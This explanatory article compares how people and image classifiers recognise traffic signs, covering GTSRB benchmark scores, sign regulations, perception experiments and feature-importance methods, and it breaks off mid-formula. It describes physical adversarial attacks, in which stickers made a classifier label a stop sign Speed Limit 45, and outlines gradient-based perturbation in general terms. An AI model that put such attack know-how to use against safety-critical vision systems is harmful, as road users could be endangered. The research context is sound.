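# How People and Machines Recognise Altered Traffic Signs

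## Traffic signs, sign classifiers and the human benchmark

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding a road sign and working out what it means. Drivers do it by eye, and cars with driver assistance do it with a camera and a trained model. On ordinary photographs of signs, the best models have made fewer mistakes than people since 2011, but altered signs have proved harder for them. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes a test in which an image classifier labelled a real stop sign Speed Limit 45 after researchers added stickers that resembled graffiti or street art. A person immediately recognises the stickered sign as a stop sign. In a drive-by test, the classifier correctly labelled every frame of an unaltered stop sign.

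### What a sign encodes

A feature is any property of an image that a person or a model can use as evidence about what the image shows. Examples include outlines, colours, words, pictograms, and local patterns of edges too small to have names. Regulations require road signs to carry several large features at once.

The US national manual on signs and signals, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), reserves the octagon for STOP, the downward-pointing triangle for YIELD and the sideways pennant for NO PASSING ZONE. It gives most warning signs a diamond shape. The stated purpose is prompt recognition, since drivers can tell the class of sign from its shape and colour before they can read the words. Words, symbols or arrows then give the specific message. Position is also a clue, as FHWA requires a stop sign to stand to the right of the drivers it applies to,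 before they enter the intersection, and advises against placing it more than 50 feet from the edge of the road being crossed.

Most of Europe follows a treaty signed in Vienna, the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), which relies more on symbols, using them instead of words wherever possible. Each class of sign has characteristic shapes and colours. Signs that prohibit something are generally circles with a wide red border. The stop sign is a red octagon that still carries the word "stop", in English or the local language, in white letters at least a third as high as the sign.

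These features partly overlap. A driver who cannot read the alphabet on a stop sign can still recognise it by its octagonal shape and red colour. A driver who sees it from behind has only the outline, and FHWA advises against mounting a second sign on the back that would stick out and hide that outline. But outline and colour mostly identify the class of sign, and drivers need what is in the middle to tell signs within a class apart. German 30 and 80 km/h limit signs have the same circle, red border and white background, and differ only in the first digit.

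Many American signs have even fewer visual cues to identify them. Most are white rectangles of varying proportions, as *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2015) points out, and many carry their message in text alone. The stop sign is the exception because it looks the same in both systems and stands out strongly from its background. It has about the most redundant cues of any road sign, so it is surprising when a classifier gets it wrong.

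### From pixels to a class score

A classifier is a model that assigns a cropped image to one of a fixed set of sign classes. A person or program must first find the sign in the scene and crop it out.

A team from the Swiss institute IDSIA built the most accurate sign classifier of 2011 from convolutional neural networks. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, gives the layout of one of these networks. The input is a crop scaled to 48 by 48 pixels in three colour channels, or 6,912 numbers. The first layer slides 100 filters across the crop, each a grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At every position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. This gives 100 maps of 42 by 42 values. A pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block,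 which shrinks the maps to 21 by 21 and makes a pattern's exact position matter less. Two more rounds of filtering and pooling leave 250 maps of 3 by 3. A layer of 300 units combines those 2,250 values, and the last layer turns the 300 outputs into 43 scores, one for each class of sign.

A standard formula converts the scores z₁ to z₄₃ into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₄₃)]

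The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Because the 43 probabilities must add up to one, such a network cannot output "none of these" or "a damaged sign".

The network learns its filters during training. As the IDSIA team explains in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, training starts from random weights and adjusts them after every image. A loss function measures the error, which is large when the correct class receives a low probability, and each adjustment moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure rewards only the right label. If a patch of edges near the rim separates stop signs from speed limits in the training images as well as the letters do, the network can learn to use the patch instead, and its accuracy on similar images will not reveal this.

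A detector is a model that finds signs in a whole scene and labels them. This is closer to what a car needs, but a detector can also miss a sign or report one where there is none. Møgelmose and colleagues describe sign recognition as two layers, detection followed by classification. In 2015 they considered classification largely solved and detection not quite solved.

The test data differ too. The German detection benchmark, described in *SMDDFNet* (2025), consists of 900 street photographs with zero to six signs in each, some only 16 pixels across. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence* (2025) reports both kinds of score. A classifier reached 100% accuracy on German crops, while two detectors reached recall (the share of real signs found) of 98.0% and 96.6% on full images. The detector results need some caution because the paper pairs the 98.0% recall and a perfect precision with an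 F1 score of 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should be 0.99. The distinction between classifiers and detectors also matters for the stop sign, because the stickers fooled a classifier. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a 2017 test in which the leading detectors of the day withstood the same attack.

Those stickers were an adversarial perturbation, meaning a change computed to make a model err. Such a change can be digital, made to an image file, or physical, made to the sign itself. Dirt and ordinary graffiti also alter signs, but nobody computes them to mislead a model. To compute a perturbation, an attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. IEEE's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes methods that use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input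 increases the loss fastest. Given an image x of class y, the attacker seeks a change δ that makes the classifier assign x + δ to a class other than y. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong class, which was Speed Limit 45 in the sticker experiment.

The second condition is that the altered image should still look harmless to a person. Without it the idea would be trivial, since anyone can defeat a classifier by painting the sign black. Because the definition depends on how people see the sign, we need to know how well they read signs.

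### The German benchmark and its human volunteers

The best-known answer comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen ran as a competition at a neural-network conference in 2011. They recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads in March, October and November 2010, and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs. They then dropped any sign with fewer than 30 images and any class with fewer than nine signs. From each remaining sign they kept 30 images, evenly spaced over the car's approach. Otherwise, signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs and low speed limits, would have filled the set with near-identical images.

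The remaining 51,840 images fall into 43 classes, and the signs in them range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels. About a quarter of the images, 12,630, formed the final test set. The organisers never divided images of the same physical sign between the training and test sets, so that no classifier would be tested on a sign it had trained on. With 30 images per sign, the test set covers about 421 physical signs.

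Stallkamp and colleagues ran two experiments with people on this test set. In both, volunteers saw three views of each crop: the original, an enlarged copy, and an enlarged copy with the contrast increased for dark or washed-out images. They then clicked one of 43 buttons. The first experiment divided the test set among 32 people in random batches of 400, so each image appeared exactly once. This measures average performance, but a volunteer's low score could reflect either carelessness or a hard batch.

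The second experiment dealt with that by having one person classify all 12,630 images. The researchers first gave eight candidates the same 500 images from a separate part of the data and picked the one who did best, much as an engineer picks the best of several trained models. The trial also helped the candidates get used to how odd low-quality crops look. The chosen person then worked through the test set over several sessions to limit fatigue.

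These arrangements improved on the competition's preliminary round, in which 36 people each classified 350 images with two views to choose from. In that round, the program moved to the next image as soon as a volunteer clicked, and some volunteers reported clicking by accident.

The final results, as percentages of images classified correctly:

| | All signs | Speed limits | Other prohibitions | End of restriction | Mandatory | Danger | Unique shapes |
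|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA committee of networks | 99.46 | 99.47 | 99.93 | 99.72 | 99.89 | 99.07 | 99.22 |
| Selected person | 99.22 | 98.32 | 99.87 | 98.89 | 100.00 | 99.21 | 100.00 |
| Average person | 98.84 | 97.63 | 99.93 | 98.89 | 99.72 | 98.67 | 100.00 |
| Multi-scale network | 98.31 | 98.61 | 99.87 | 94.44 | 97.18 | 98.03 | 98.63 |
| Random forest | 96.14 | 95.95 | 99.13 | 87.50 | 99.27 | 92.08 | 98.73 |

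The winning entry was a committee of networks that were trained on differently processed copies of the images and gave a joint answer. Each network took about two hours to train and the whole committee took about 50, which implies some 25 networks. The committee beat the selected person, who beat every other algorithm in the comparison by a wide statistical margin.

The committee made 68 errors, against about 98 for the human benchmark. The set contains 30 pictures of each individual sign, so the gap is equivalent to the pictures of just one sign. The difference was reported as statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the test treats every image as a separate trial, and pictures of the same sign are hardly independent. It is therefore safer to say that the committee is about as good as a careful person than to say that it is better.

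More than 70% of the selected person's errors were on speed limits, and most of the rest were on danger signs. Signs within each of these groups share an outline and colours, so they differ only in a digit or a small pictogram. Among danger signs, the person typically confused similar dark shapes, such as the exclamation mark with the traffic light or the winding road with the leaping deer. The person made no errors on mandatory signs or on signs with a unique shape.

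Nearly all of people's errors came from images too small to read, even when enlarged. The selected person made no errors on images larger than 45 pixels, and the 32 volunteers together made none above 75 pixels. The algorithms also did worst on the smallest images, but their accuracy fell again on the largest ones, where the car was close to the sign and motion had blurred or doubled the picture.

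More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a yellow-and-white diamond that marks a priority road. The committee misclassified about half the images of that sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. People have no difficulty with those images because no other sign in the set has that shape. The committee also misclassified a few signs with reflections or graffiti across them, and two crops that an annotator had centred badly. The researchers note that people classify these images easily.

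A later network reached 99.71%, or about 37 errors, on the benchmark's public leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*. It uses spatial transformers, modules that learn to shift, rotate and rescale the image before the next layer processes it. The human entry on the leaderboard is still the 98.84% average from 2011.

The field has since moved to larger and more varied data. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged the German set with many others into a collection of more than a million images in 454 categories from around the world. They tested models on regions left out of training, on rare signs and on unclear images, because high accuracy on a benchmark does not necessarily carry over to real roads. The German set could not show whether it does, because it contains only one country's signs in daylight.

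### Why equal scores do not mean equal features

A classifier can score about as well as people without reading signs the way they do. In the competition, the multi-scale network in the table, from a team at New York University, discarded colour before doing anything else and still reached 98.31%, half a percentage point below the average person. Red, blue and yellow are among the main features regulators use to show drivers which class a sign belongs to, but the other features in these images carried enough information to make up for most of the loss.

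Such a difference may have lowered the algorithms' scores in the preliminary round. Signs that tell drivers to pass on the right or left stand low enough to reach easily, and Stallkamp and colleagues observed that stickers and spray paint often deface them. People scored 99.72% on the blue mandatory group, which includes these signs, while the two leading entries scored 97.89% and 97.78%. The algorithms' usual mistake was to label a blue sign as a speed limit. The organisers attributed this to the input most teams had chosen, which recorded the directions of edges but not colour. Both kinds of sign are round, so they were hard to distinguish without colour when the arrow was half covered. The IDSIA team dropped its edge-based component for the final round, and its score on mandatory signs rose to 99.89%. Other things also changed, including the test images, so the improvement cannot be attributed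 to colour alone.

There is a more general way to ask whether two readers use the same evidence, which is to check whether they fail on the same images. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) makes the point that two systems with the same average accuracy can still differ in which images they get wrong, and in what they mistake them for. Counting shared successes and failures is not enough, since two accurate systems will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

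κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, the two agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If they have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of zero means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a kappa of one means that they fail on exactly the same images.

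The German scores show why the correction is needed. If the committee and the selected person made errors independently, they would still agree on about 98.7% of images by chance (0.9946 × 0.9922 + 0.0054 × 0.0078). On average, they would both be wrong on about half an image in the whole test set. When both accuracies are close to 100%, a high rate of agreement is therefore almost worthless as evidence of a shared method.

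In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos (2020) applied this measure to people and convolutional networks recognising everyday objects. Their errors coincided only slightly more often than expected by chance, and Geirhos concluded that the two were probably using very different strategies. The images were not road signs and the networks are now old, so the result does not transfer directly to current sign classifiers. It does show that, in practice, people and networks can be similarly accurate but make different errors.

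The human scores also show that people do not need a sign's surroundings to read it when it is clean. The German crops include a margin of only about 10% around the sign, so the volunteers could not see the junction, the road layout or other traffic. They still got almost everything right, even though they saw only one picture at a time, whereas a driver sees the sign continuously while approaching it. Surroundings may well help a driver once a sign is damaged.

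### The American signs behind the sticker experiment

The classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign was trained on images from the LISA dataset, from the University of California, San Diego, and had no connection to the German competition. UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 types of US sign, with 7,855 labelled examples on 6,610 video frames. The frames come from several cameras, some in colour and some in greyscale, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. Møgelmose and colleagues later nearly doubled the collection with sharper colour footage from around San Diego. They noted that the sunny Californian weather is a drawback in both parts, so neither is much use for testing recognition in rain or fog.

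Researchers who study attacks on sign classifiers usually work with a small part of LISA. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) uses a typical subset, limited to the 16 sign types with the best-quality images to avoid blurred images and very rare classes. It has 3,509 training images and 1,148 validation images, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The network, known as LISA-CNN, has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The paper's version reached 98.69% accuracy on the validation images and correctly labelled all 40 stop signs in the paper's test.

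The original LISA-CNN, the network used in the sticker experiment, was less accurate. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) gives its reported accuracy as 91%, although it made no mistakes on the unaltered signs that the 2021 researchers photographed themselves. Its 91% on American signs is not strictly comparable with the 98.84% on German signs, but nothing suggests that this small network recognised signs as well as people do. The classifier that scored better than people was a different one from the classifier that misread the stop sign, and the two were trained on different countries' signs.

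## How people recognise a sign from symbols, words and surroundings

The volunteers in the German benchmark looked at cropped images of signs. A driver must first notice the sign among parked cars and shop fronts, then sort it by shape and colour, read its word or symbol, and check that its meaning fits the location. Psychologists have tested noticing and reading with real road signs, but most of what they know about how surroundings, or the intact letters of a damaged word, help people comes from experiments with other material.

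### Noticing the sign

Drivers can miss even a bright, colourful sign. Parmet, Shinar and colleagues, in *The relation between driving experience and recognition of road signs relative to their locations*, separate two meanings of "conspicuous". An object may catch the eye of someone who is not looking for it, or someone who is looking for it may find it quickly. They conclude from earlier experiments that conspicuity depends more on the driver's attention and expectations than on how visible the object is. Theeuwes (1991), in *Visual search of traffic scenes*, similarly cites laboratory studies in which highly conspicuous objects did not capture people's attention on their own, although people picked them out very efficiently when the task required it.

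Theeuwes then tested what happens when a target is in an unlikely place. In the experiment, 72 licensed drivers looked at black-and-white photographs of traffic scenes. On each trial a driver read the name of a target (traffic sign, cyclist or car) and saw the scene without the target for half a second. After a jumbled masking image the scene reappeared, half the time with the target, and the driver pressed a button for "present" or "absent". One group of 24 saw targets only in likely places, such as a sign on the right of a crossing. Another 24 saw them only in unlikely places, such as the left, and a third group saw a mixture. Theeuwes made many of the pairs by mirror-reversing a photograph, so that the target was equally visible in both versions.

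Drivers missed significantly more targets in the unlikely places. They were also slightly slower to find them, but not significantly so. Theeuwes explains that people check the likely places and answer "absent" if they find nothing there. Drivers in the second group did not change how they searched, even though they never found a target in a likely place over two runs of 44 trials. Theeuwes and Hagenzieker (1991) describe the same kind of experiment and the same scene-dependent scanning in a conference paper also called *Visual search of traffic scenes*.

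Of the 22 scenes with a target, only nine had a sign as the target, and most of the others had a cyclist. The statistical result is therefore about road scenes in general. Theeuwes dropped one of the nine because the sign was too small for anyone to see. In seven of the other eight, drivers found the sign faster in the likely place, but Theeuwes reports no statistical test for this scene-by-scene comparison.

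Parmet and colleagues studied only signs, and asked whether the expectation comes from experience. They tested 40 drivers in Israel, where traffic keeps right. Half were experienced (at least five years of driving) and half were new (at most six months). Each driver saw 160 street photographs for 2.5 seconds each, and after each one said whether it had contained a given object. Eight of the photographs contained a "no left turn" or "no right turn" sign, which the researchers had moved to the left or right kerb with image-editing software. They counted a sign as identified only if the driver reported it and an eye tracker recorded at least one look at it.

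They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of identifying the sign:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 1.514 − 1.385E + 2.649RE − 0.818RN

E is 1 for an experienced driver, R is 1 for a sign on the right, and N is 1 for the "no right turn" sign. Otherwise each is 0. The equation gives these probabilities:

| | No left turn, on the right | No right turn, on the right | Either sign, on the left |
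|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers | 94% | 88% | 53% |
| New drivers | 82% | 67% | 82% |

Five years of practice made drivers better at seeing signs on the right and much worse at seeing them on the left. Some of the figures are less reliable than others, because the researchers removed terms that did not improve the model's fit. This made some figures identical, such as the 53% for both signs on the left. The whole result is also based on only a few junctions.

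Looking in the wrong direction explains only part of the loss. To have a 95% chance of identifying a sign, experienced drivers needed to look at it for a total of 233 milliseconds when it was on the right and 372 milliseconds when it was on the left. So a misplaced sign seems harder to take in even once drivers are looking at it. But the drivers chose how long to look, and a longer look may reflect difficulty as well as help overcome it. Parmet and colleagues also cite a 1993 study by Theeuwes and Hagenzieker, in which people took about 130 milliseconds longer to detect a target in an unexpected place and then looked at it for 94 milliseconds longer.

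*Sign location, sign recognition, and driver expectancies* (Borowsky, Shinar and Parmet, 2008) reports the same effect for 20 experienced drivers and the "no right turn" sign. Women did much better than men and were less sensitive to the sign's position. The 40-driver study does not support this sex difference, since sex was among the variables that dropped out of its model. The effect of position is better supported, but Borowsky, Shinar and Parmet all worked on the larger study too, and it used similar pictures, so the two studies are hardly independent.

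### Sorting it by outline and colour

A driver who has found the sign can recognise it using the code of outlines, colours, symbols and words set by regulations. Kim, Henson and colleagues at Bosch, which needs labelled photographs of signs from many countries, formalised this code in *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020). Their Road Sign Ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary of the parts a sign can have and the relations between them.

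The ontology has 11 shapes for the physical plate and 9 shapes that can be printed on it, such as arrows, circles and diagonal lines. It also has 11 colours, which can apply to the foreground, background or border. Pictograms fall into six groups: animals, people, vehicles, infrastructure, nature and everything else. Text has a type as well as wording, so "30" on a speed limit sign is a speed and the word on a town's entrance sign is a name. Each sign can also be linked to the convention it follows. The three main ones are the Vienna Convention, the American manual and a southern African system.

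A German speed limit sign can be described as a round plate with a white background, a red border and a text of the type "speed". Changing the text changes the limit, but the sign may no longer be a speed limit if its border and background change. Sign designs are regular enough for software to work out a sign's category from its colours and shapes.

People can often work out a sign they have never seen if they know its parts. In the European system, a red ring means a prohibition or a limit, and its contents show what it applies to, so a driver can work out that a red ring around a tractor means tractors may not enter. The reader still has to infer part of the message, because a ring around "30" allows driving at 30 and forbids only going faster, while a ring around a tractor forbids tractors altogether. A diagonal bar is also ambiguous, since it forbids the turn when it crosses a turning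 arrow but ends an earlier limit when it crosses a number.

Kim and colleagues hired online workers to describe official drawings of American and German signs. The task did not require knowing what the signs meant, so the results show how much people can recognise without knowing the rules. Workers got 98% of the answers right on most questions about shapes, icons and text, and driving experience made no visible difference to the quality of their work. But they got 35% of the answers wrong on details that modify a sign's message. Some did not recognise that the hours printed on a no-parking sign limit when it applies, and some gave the unit of a speed limit as "miles" instead of miles per hour.

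A sign's parts also narrow the choice quickly. When an annotator searches the collection by visible features, the number of candidate signs falls from 845 to an average of 8.92, a reduction of 98.9%. The annotator must still choose among about nine signs, which fits the finding that the German volunteers confused signs within a class but hardly ever between classes.

Some features matter less than the regulations might suggest. *The influence of sign variations on drivers' comprehension* (Ben-Bassat and Shinar, 2018) found that a yellow or a white background made no difference to how well drivers understood a sign. Drivers may still need colour to find a sign, or to classify one whose pictogram has worn away, but a comprehension test with intact signs does not measure these uses.

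### Reading the pictogram

People see the parts of a sign accurately, but they often get the meaning wrong. *Ergonomic factors affecting comprehension levels of traffic signs* (Berrio, Barrero and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 studies from 26 countries, covering 931 signs. An international standard requires 67% of people to understand a sign, and a stricter American standard requires 85%. Of the signs tested, 53.3% fell below the international standard and only 23.1% met the American one.

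These figures combine results from quite different tests. Some researchers asked people to explain a sign in their own words, while others gave them a list of answers, often without reporting how plausible the wrong answers were. Researchers may also prefer to test signs they suspect are confusing, so the figures don't show that drivers misunderstand half the signs they pass. The differences between signs are probably more informative. In country after country, more than 90% of people understood "road works" and "no U-turn", while hardly anyone understood some other signs. Only 6.7% of the people shown one existing sign for a narrow bridge understood it.

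Some errors are dangerous because people take the sign to mean its opposite, as more than 10% of participants did with "end of speed limit". The two uses of the diagonal bar may partly explain this, since a driver who reads the bar as "forbidden" will see a number and a prohibition, as on a speed limit sign.

Adding text to a symbol makes a sign much easier to understand. Berrio and colleagues describe an experiment by Shinar and Vogelzang (2013) that showed people 30 signs as symbols, as text, and as both together. People gave a fully correct answer 53.1% of the time for symbols alone and 95.2% of the time for symbols with text. Text also shortened the time they needed, especially for unfamiliar signs. But it only helps people who can read the language, and Berrio and colleagues cite other researchers who think the benefit is limited to local road users. The National Academies' *Human Factors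 Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) also warn that long or complicated wording makes a sign harder to understand, whatever the size of the letters.

Familiarity is the other big influence, and it limits how much the code can help a driver. *Ergonomic Design Improves Cross-Cultural Road Sign Comprehension* (Ben-Bassat, Shinar and colleagues, 2021) compared existing signs with redesigned ones in five countries. The redesigns followed principles such as matching the symbol closely to the thing it stands for, and drivers generally understood them better. But according to Berrio and colleagues, the new "no motorcycles" sign scored 45.4%, against 96.7% for the old one. If drivers worked out every sign from its parts, a sensible redesign should not score so much lower. They seem to recognise common signs as whole designs from memory, and to use the code mainly when memory fails.

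The stop sign has both advantages, since drivers know it well and its one word is also its instruction.

### Recovering a damaged word

People can still read the word on a stop sign after some damage, partly because seeing a whole word helps them identify its letters. Psychologists have known since the late 1960s that people identify a letter more accurately inside a word than on its own or in a jumble of letters, a finding called the word superiority effect. In the standard experiment, a word such as WORK appears for a fraction of a second, a mask replaces it, and the reader has to say whether the last letter was K or D. WORK and WORD are both words, so a reader who missed the letter cannot guess it from their knowledge of English, and the advantage must arise while they are reading.

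The best-known explanation is McClelland and Rumelhart's interactive activation model (1981), a network with three layers of units that stand for strokes, letters and words. Strokes in the image raise the activity of letters that contain them and lower the activity of letters that do not. Active letters do the same for words. Activity also flows back from words to letters, so a word that fits most of the evidence strengthens all its letters, even one with half its strokes missing. The words inhibit one another until one dominates. Common words start with a small advantage.

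Suppose a sticker covers some or all of the O in STOP. The S, T and P fit both STOP and STEP. If a curve is still visible at the edge of the sticker, it is evidence for O and against E, so STOP becomes more active than STEP, which in turn makes the O easier to recognise. If the O is completely hidden, the remaining letters fit both words equally well. If the T is hidden instead, the word could also be SHOP or SLOP, and if the S is hidden, it could be ATOP. In each case, the driver can also use the sign's colour, shape and location, since a red octagon at a junction never carries the word STEP or SHOP. One or two letters may be enough to tell STOP from the other words that belong on such a sign.

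All this is inference from research on reading. Participants in those experiments had too little time to look at undamaged print, whereas a driver approaching a stickered sign has seconds to look but cannot see some of the ink. A sticker can also add strokes that belong to other letters, which in the model would support the wrong words. Still, people use this skill on every page they read, so it probably works on road signs too.

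### Checking it against the place and the traffic rules

People can also check a sign against its surroundings. A stop sign belongs at the entrance to a junction, on the side that regulations require. A speed limit of 45 makes little sense where drivers have to give way. Psychologists have mostly used drawings of everyday scenes to study whether people use such knowledge to see an object or only to judge it afterwards.

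*Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) reports the classic experiment. It lists five relations between an object and its setting: objects rest on surfaces, hide what is behind them, occur in some scenes and not in others, have usual positions within a scene, and have a usual size. In the experiment, 96 students read the name of an object and then saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to a second point. A dot then marked one location, and the students said whether the named object had been there. In many of the drawings, the object broke one or more of the relations. For example, a fire hydrant might stand on top of a mailbox.

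Students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal settings and 45.0% of those that broke a relation. Misses alone could mislead, because a person who finds a hydrant on a mailbox absurd may just say no. The researchers therefore also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, a hit is a correct "yes" and a false alarm is a wrong one. The students' d′ fell from 1.62 with no violations to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. Greater reluctance to say yes would not explain this fall alone, because it would reduce both hits and false alarms and leave d′ about the same. Plausibility also affected the students' guesses, since they made fewer false alarms when the named object was unlikely in that scene.

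Position is the relation most relevant to misplaced signs. After the researchers corrected for size, camouflage and distance from the centre of the picture, d′ was 1.05 for objects in the wrong position and 1.70 for objects in normal settings. An odd object did not make normally placed objects in the same picture harder to recognise. This suggests that the students understood the scene, and that their understanding hindered recognition of the object that did not fit.

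In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would be, and had to say whether anything was wrong with it. They spotted 88% of the violations from the same 150-millisecond glimpse. They detected violations that depend on knowing what the object is, such as a wrong position, at least as easily as an object floating in the air. People evidently start considering the scene before they have identified everything in it. A driver probably starts checking a road sign against its surroundings while still reading it.

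Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the surrounding objects were in their proper spatial relations.

*Object Identification in Context* describes a model in which a unit for the scene raises the activity of the objects that belong there, as a word unit does for its letters. In this analogy, a junction is the word and a stop sign is one of its letters. The network would also have to represent where objects are, because a hydrant on a mailbox looks wrong even though it is in the right scene. Drivers likewise ignore a stop sign on the back of a passing lorry, even near a junction, because they know the rule about where a valid sign stands.

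Surroundings may not always help people understand a sign. In *The effect of context and drivers' age on highway traffic signs comprehension* (2015), 50 young and 50 older drivers explained what 28 real Israeli signs meant, seeing them on a plain white background and in a road scene. The road scene did not improve either group's accuracy, and it slowed both groups down. The older drivers took about twice as long as the younger ones and made more mistakes.

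This is consistent with the experiments on misplaced signs, which measured something else. Expectations about the road help a driver find a sign, but once the driver is looking straight at a clean one, the road adds little information. A driver who does not know what the pictogram means will not usually learn it from seeing the street. However, the drivers in the 2015 study saw only intact signs. If half the word or most of the outline were missing, a person would have more reason to use the junction as evidence, and the experiments with drawings suggest that they could do so within a fraction of a second.

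## How a classifier weights image features, and how those weights are measured

Drivers learn road signs partly from rules, such as the rule that an octagon means stop. A classifier learns only from labelled pictures, and its training determines the weight of each feature, which is how much the decision changes when that feature is added, removed or altered. Engineers also use "weights" for the numbers that a network adjusts in training. They can read those numbers directly, but there may be millions of them, and no single one stands for the word STOP, so engineers have to estimate a feature's weight in other ways. The methods often disagree.

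### Why any separating feature will do

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe training with a simplified classifier that has only two classes. Here the classes can be "stop" (y = +1) and "not stop" (y = −1). Each feature f turns an image x into a number f(x), scaled to average zero over all images. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

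total = b + Σ w_f · f(x)

Here b is a constant, and a positive total means "stop". The simplest loss is the average of −y × total. Its slope with respect to one weight is:

∂loss / ∂w_f = −average of [y · f(x)]

Training moves each weight against this slope, so it raises the weight of any feature that tends to be positive on stop signs and negative on other signs. The formula is the same whether the feature is a word, an edge or a patch of sky, and whether or not the road authority meant it as part of the sign. Real networks learn their features together with the weights, and their losses flatten out once the answer is correct with high confidence, but their training also favours features only for how well they separate the classes.

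A classifier can use an object's surroundings to identify it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that models trained only on the backgrounds of object photographs, in nine classes, correctly classified 40–50% of ordinary photographs, compared with 11% by chance.

Road signs have typical surroundings too. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six synthetic sets of German signs in 82 classes. Three sets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as countryside behind a wildlife warning, and the other three used random backgrounds. When the test signs were in their usual surroundings, networks trained on usual surroundings were more accurate than those trained on random ones. This consistent gain shows that the networks had learned to use the background, but it was at most a few hundredths of a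 percentage point, since every network scored above 99%.

*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a traffic sign dataset from Georgia Tech, contains more than two million real and simulated images of 14 types of sign. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) showed a network trained on these images a sign that forbids a turn, and computed which part of the picture counted against the answer "stop". The computed map highlighted the bottom left corner of the image, whereas a person would say that the letters S, T, O and P are missing.

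AlRegib and Prabhushankar explain this by the choice of signs. Of the 14 classes, only the stop sign has a straight, slanted edge in that corner, so the network can rule out "stop" when that edge is missing. (They call the stop sign hexagonal rather than octagonal, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Regulators want drivers to use the outline, but this network seems to need only about an eighth of it. If so, a leaf over that corner might disrupt recognition more than a sticker over two letters. The evidence is one map and an explanation that fits it. Covering the corner of real stop signs and measuring the change in score would be a stronger test.

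### A worked example with invented weights

A small example with invented numbers shows how a person and a machine can agree on every clean sign but fail on different altered ones. Each adds up five features, and a positive total means "stop". One feature, "local contrast", is a pattern of fine edges that happened to distinguish stop signs in the training pictures.

| Feature | Person's weight | Machine's weight | Value on clean sign | Value with sticker | Value with word replaced |
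|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Word | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Location | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local contrast | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| **Person's total** | | | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| **Machine's total** | | | 6 | −1.75 | 5 |

The person and the machine both have a total of 6 on a clean sign, so no test with clean signs could distinguish them. The sticker covers half the word and reverses the local contrast. The person loses 1.5 points and still reads "stop". The machine loses a quarter of a point through the word and 7.5 points through the contrast, which makes its total negative.

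The person and the machine each fail when the features they weight most heavily are altered. If a prankster neatly pastes another word over STOP, the person's total drops to 0, which is no longer positive, while the machine's total is still 5.

Real drivers and networks are more complicated than this example. A driver who sees the wrong word on a red octagon at a junction may well suspect a prank, which no fixed set of weights can represent. In a real network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the others. But the example is useful for checking what each measure of importance measures, because the true weights are known.

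### Measuring importance in a single image

An importance map shows which parts of an image mattered most to a decision. Researchers can collect these maps from both people and models. They commonly use four methods for models.

The simplest is the input gradient. For each pixel x_i, it gives the rate at which the score y_c of class c changes as the pixel changes:

g_i = ∂y_c / ∂x_i

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). In the invented example, the gradient likewise gives the machine's five weights exactly. In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of very small changes, whereas a sticker is a large change. The gradient can also be close to zero when the network is confident. If it is calculated from the probability p instead of the score, it contains the factor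 p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so it can look as if no feature matters.

Gradient maps are also speckled, often in the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) attributes the speckling to background features that pass through a network's layers about as easily as the object's features, even though they matter far less to the decision.

Occlusion makes a large change instead. The experimenter covers a region R and records the drop in score:

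importance of R = y_c(x) − y_c(x with R covered)

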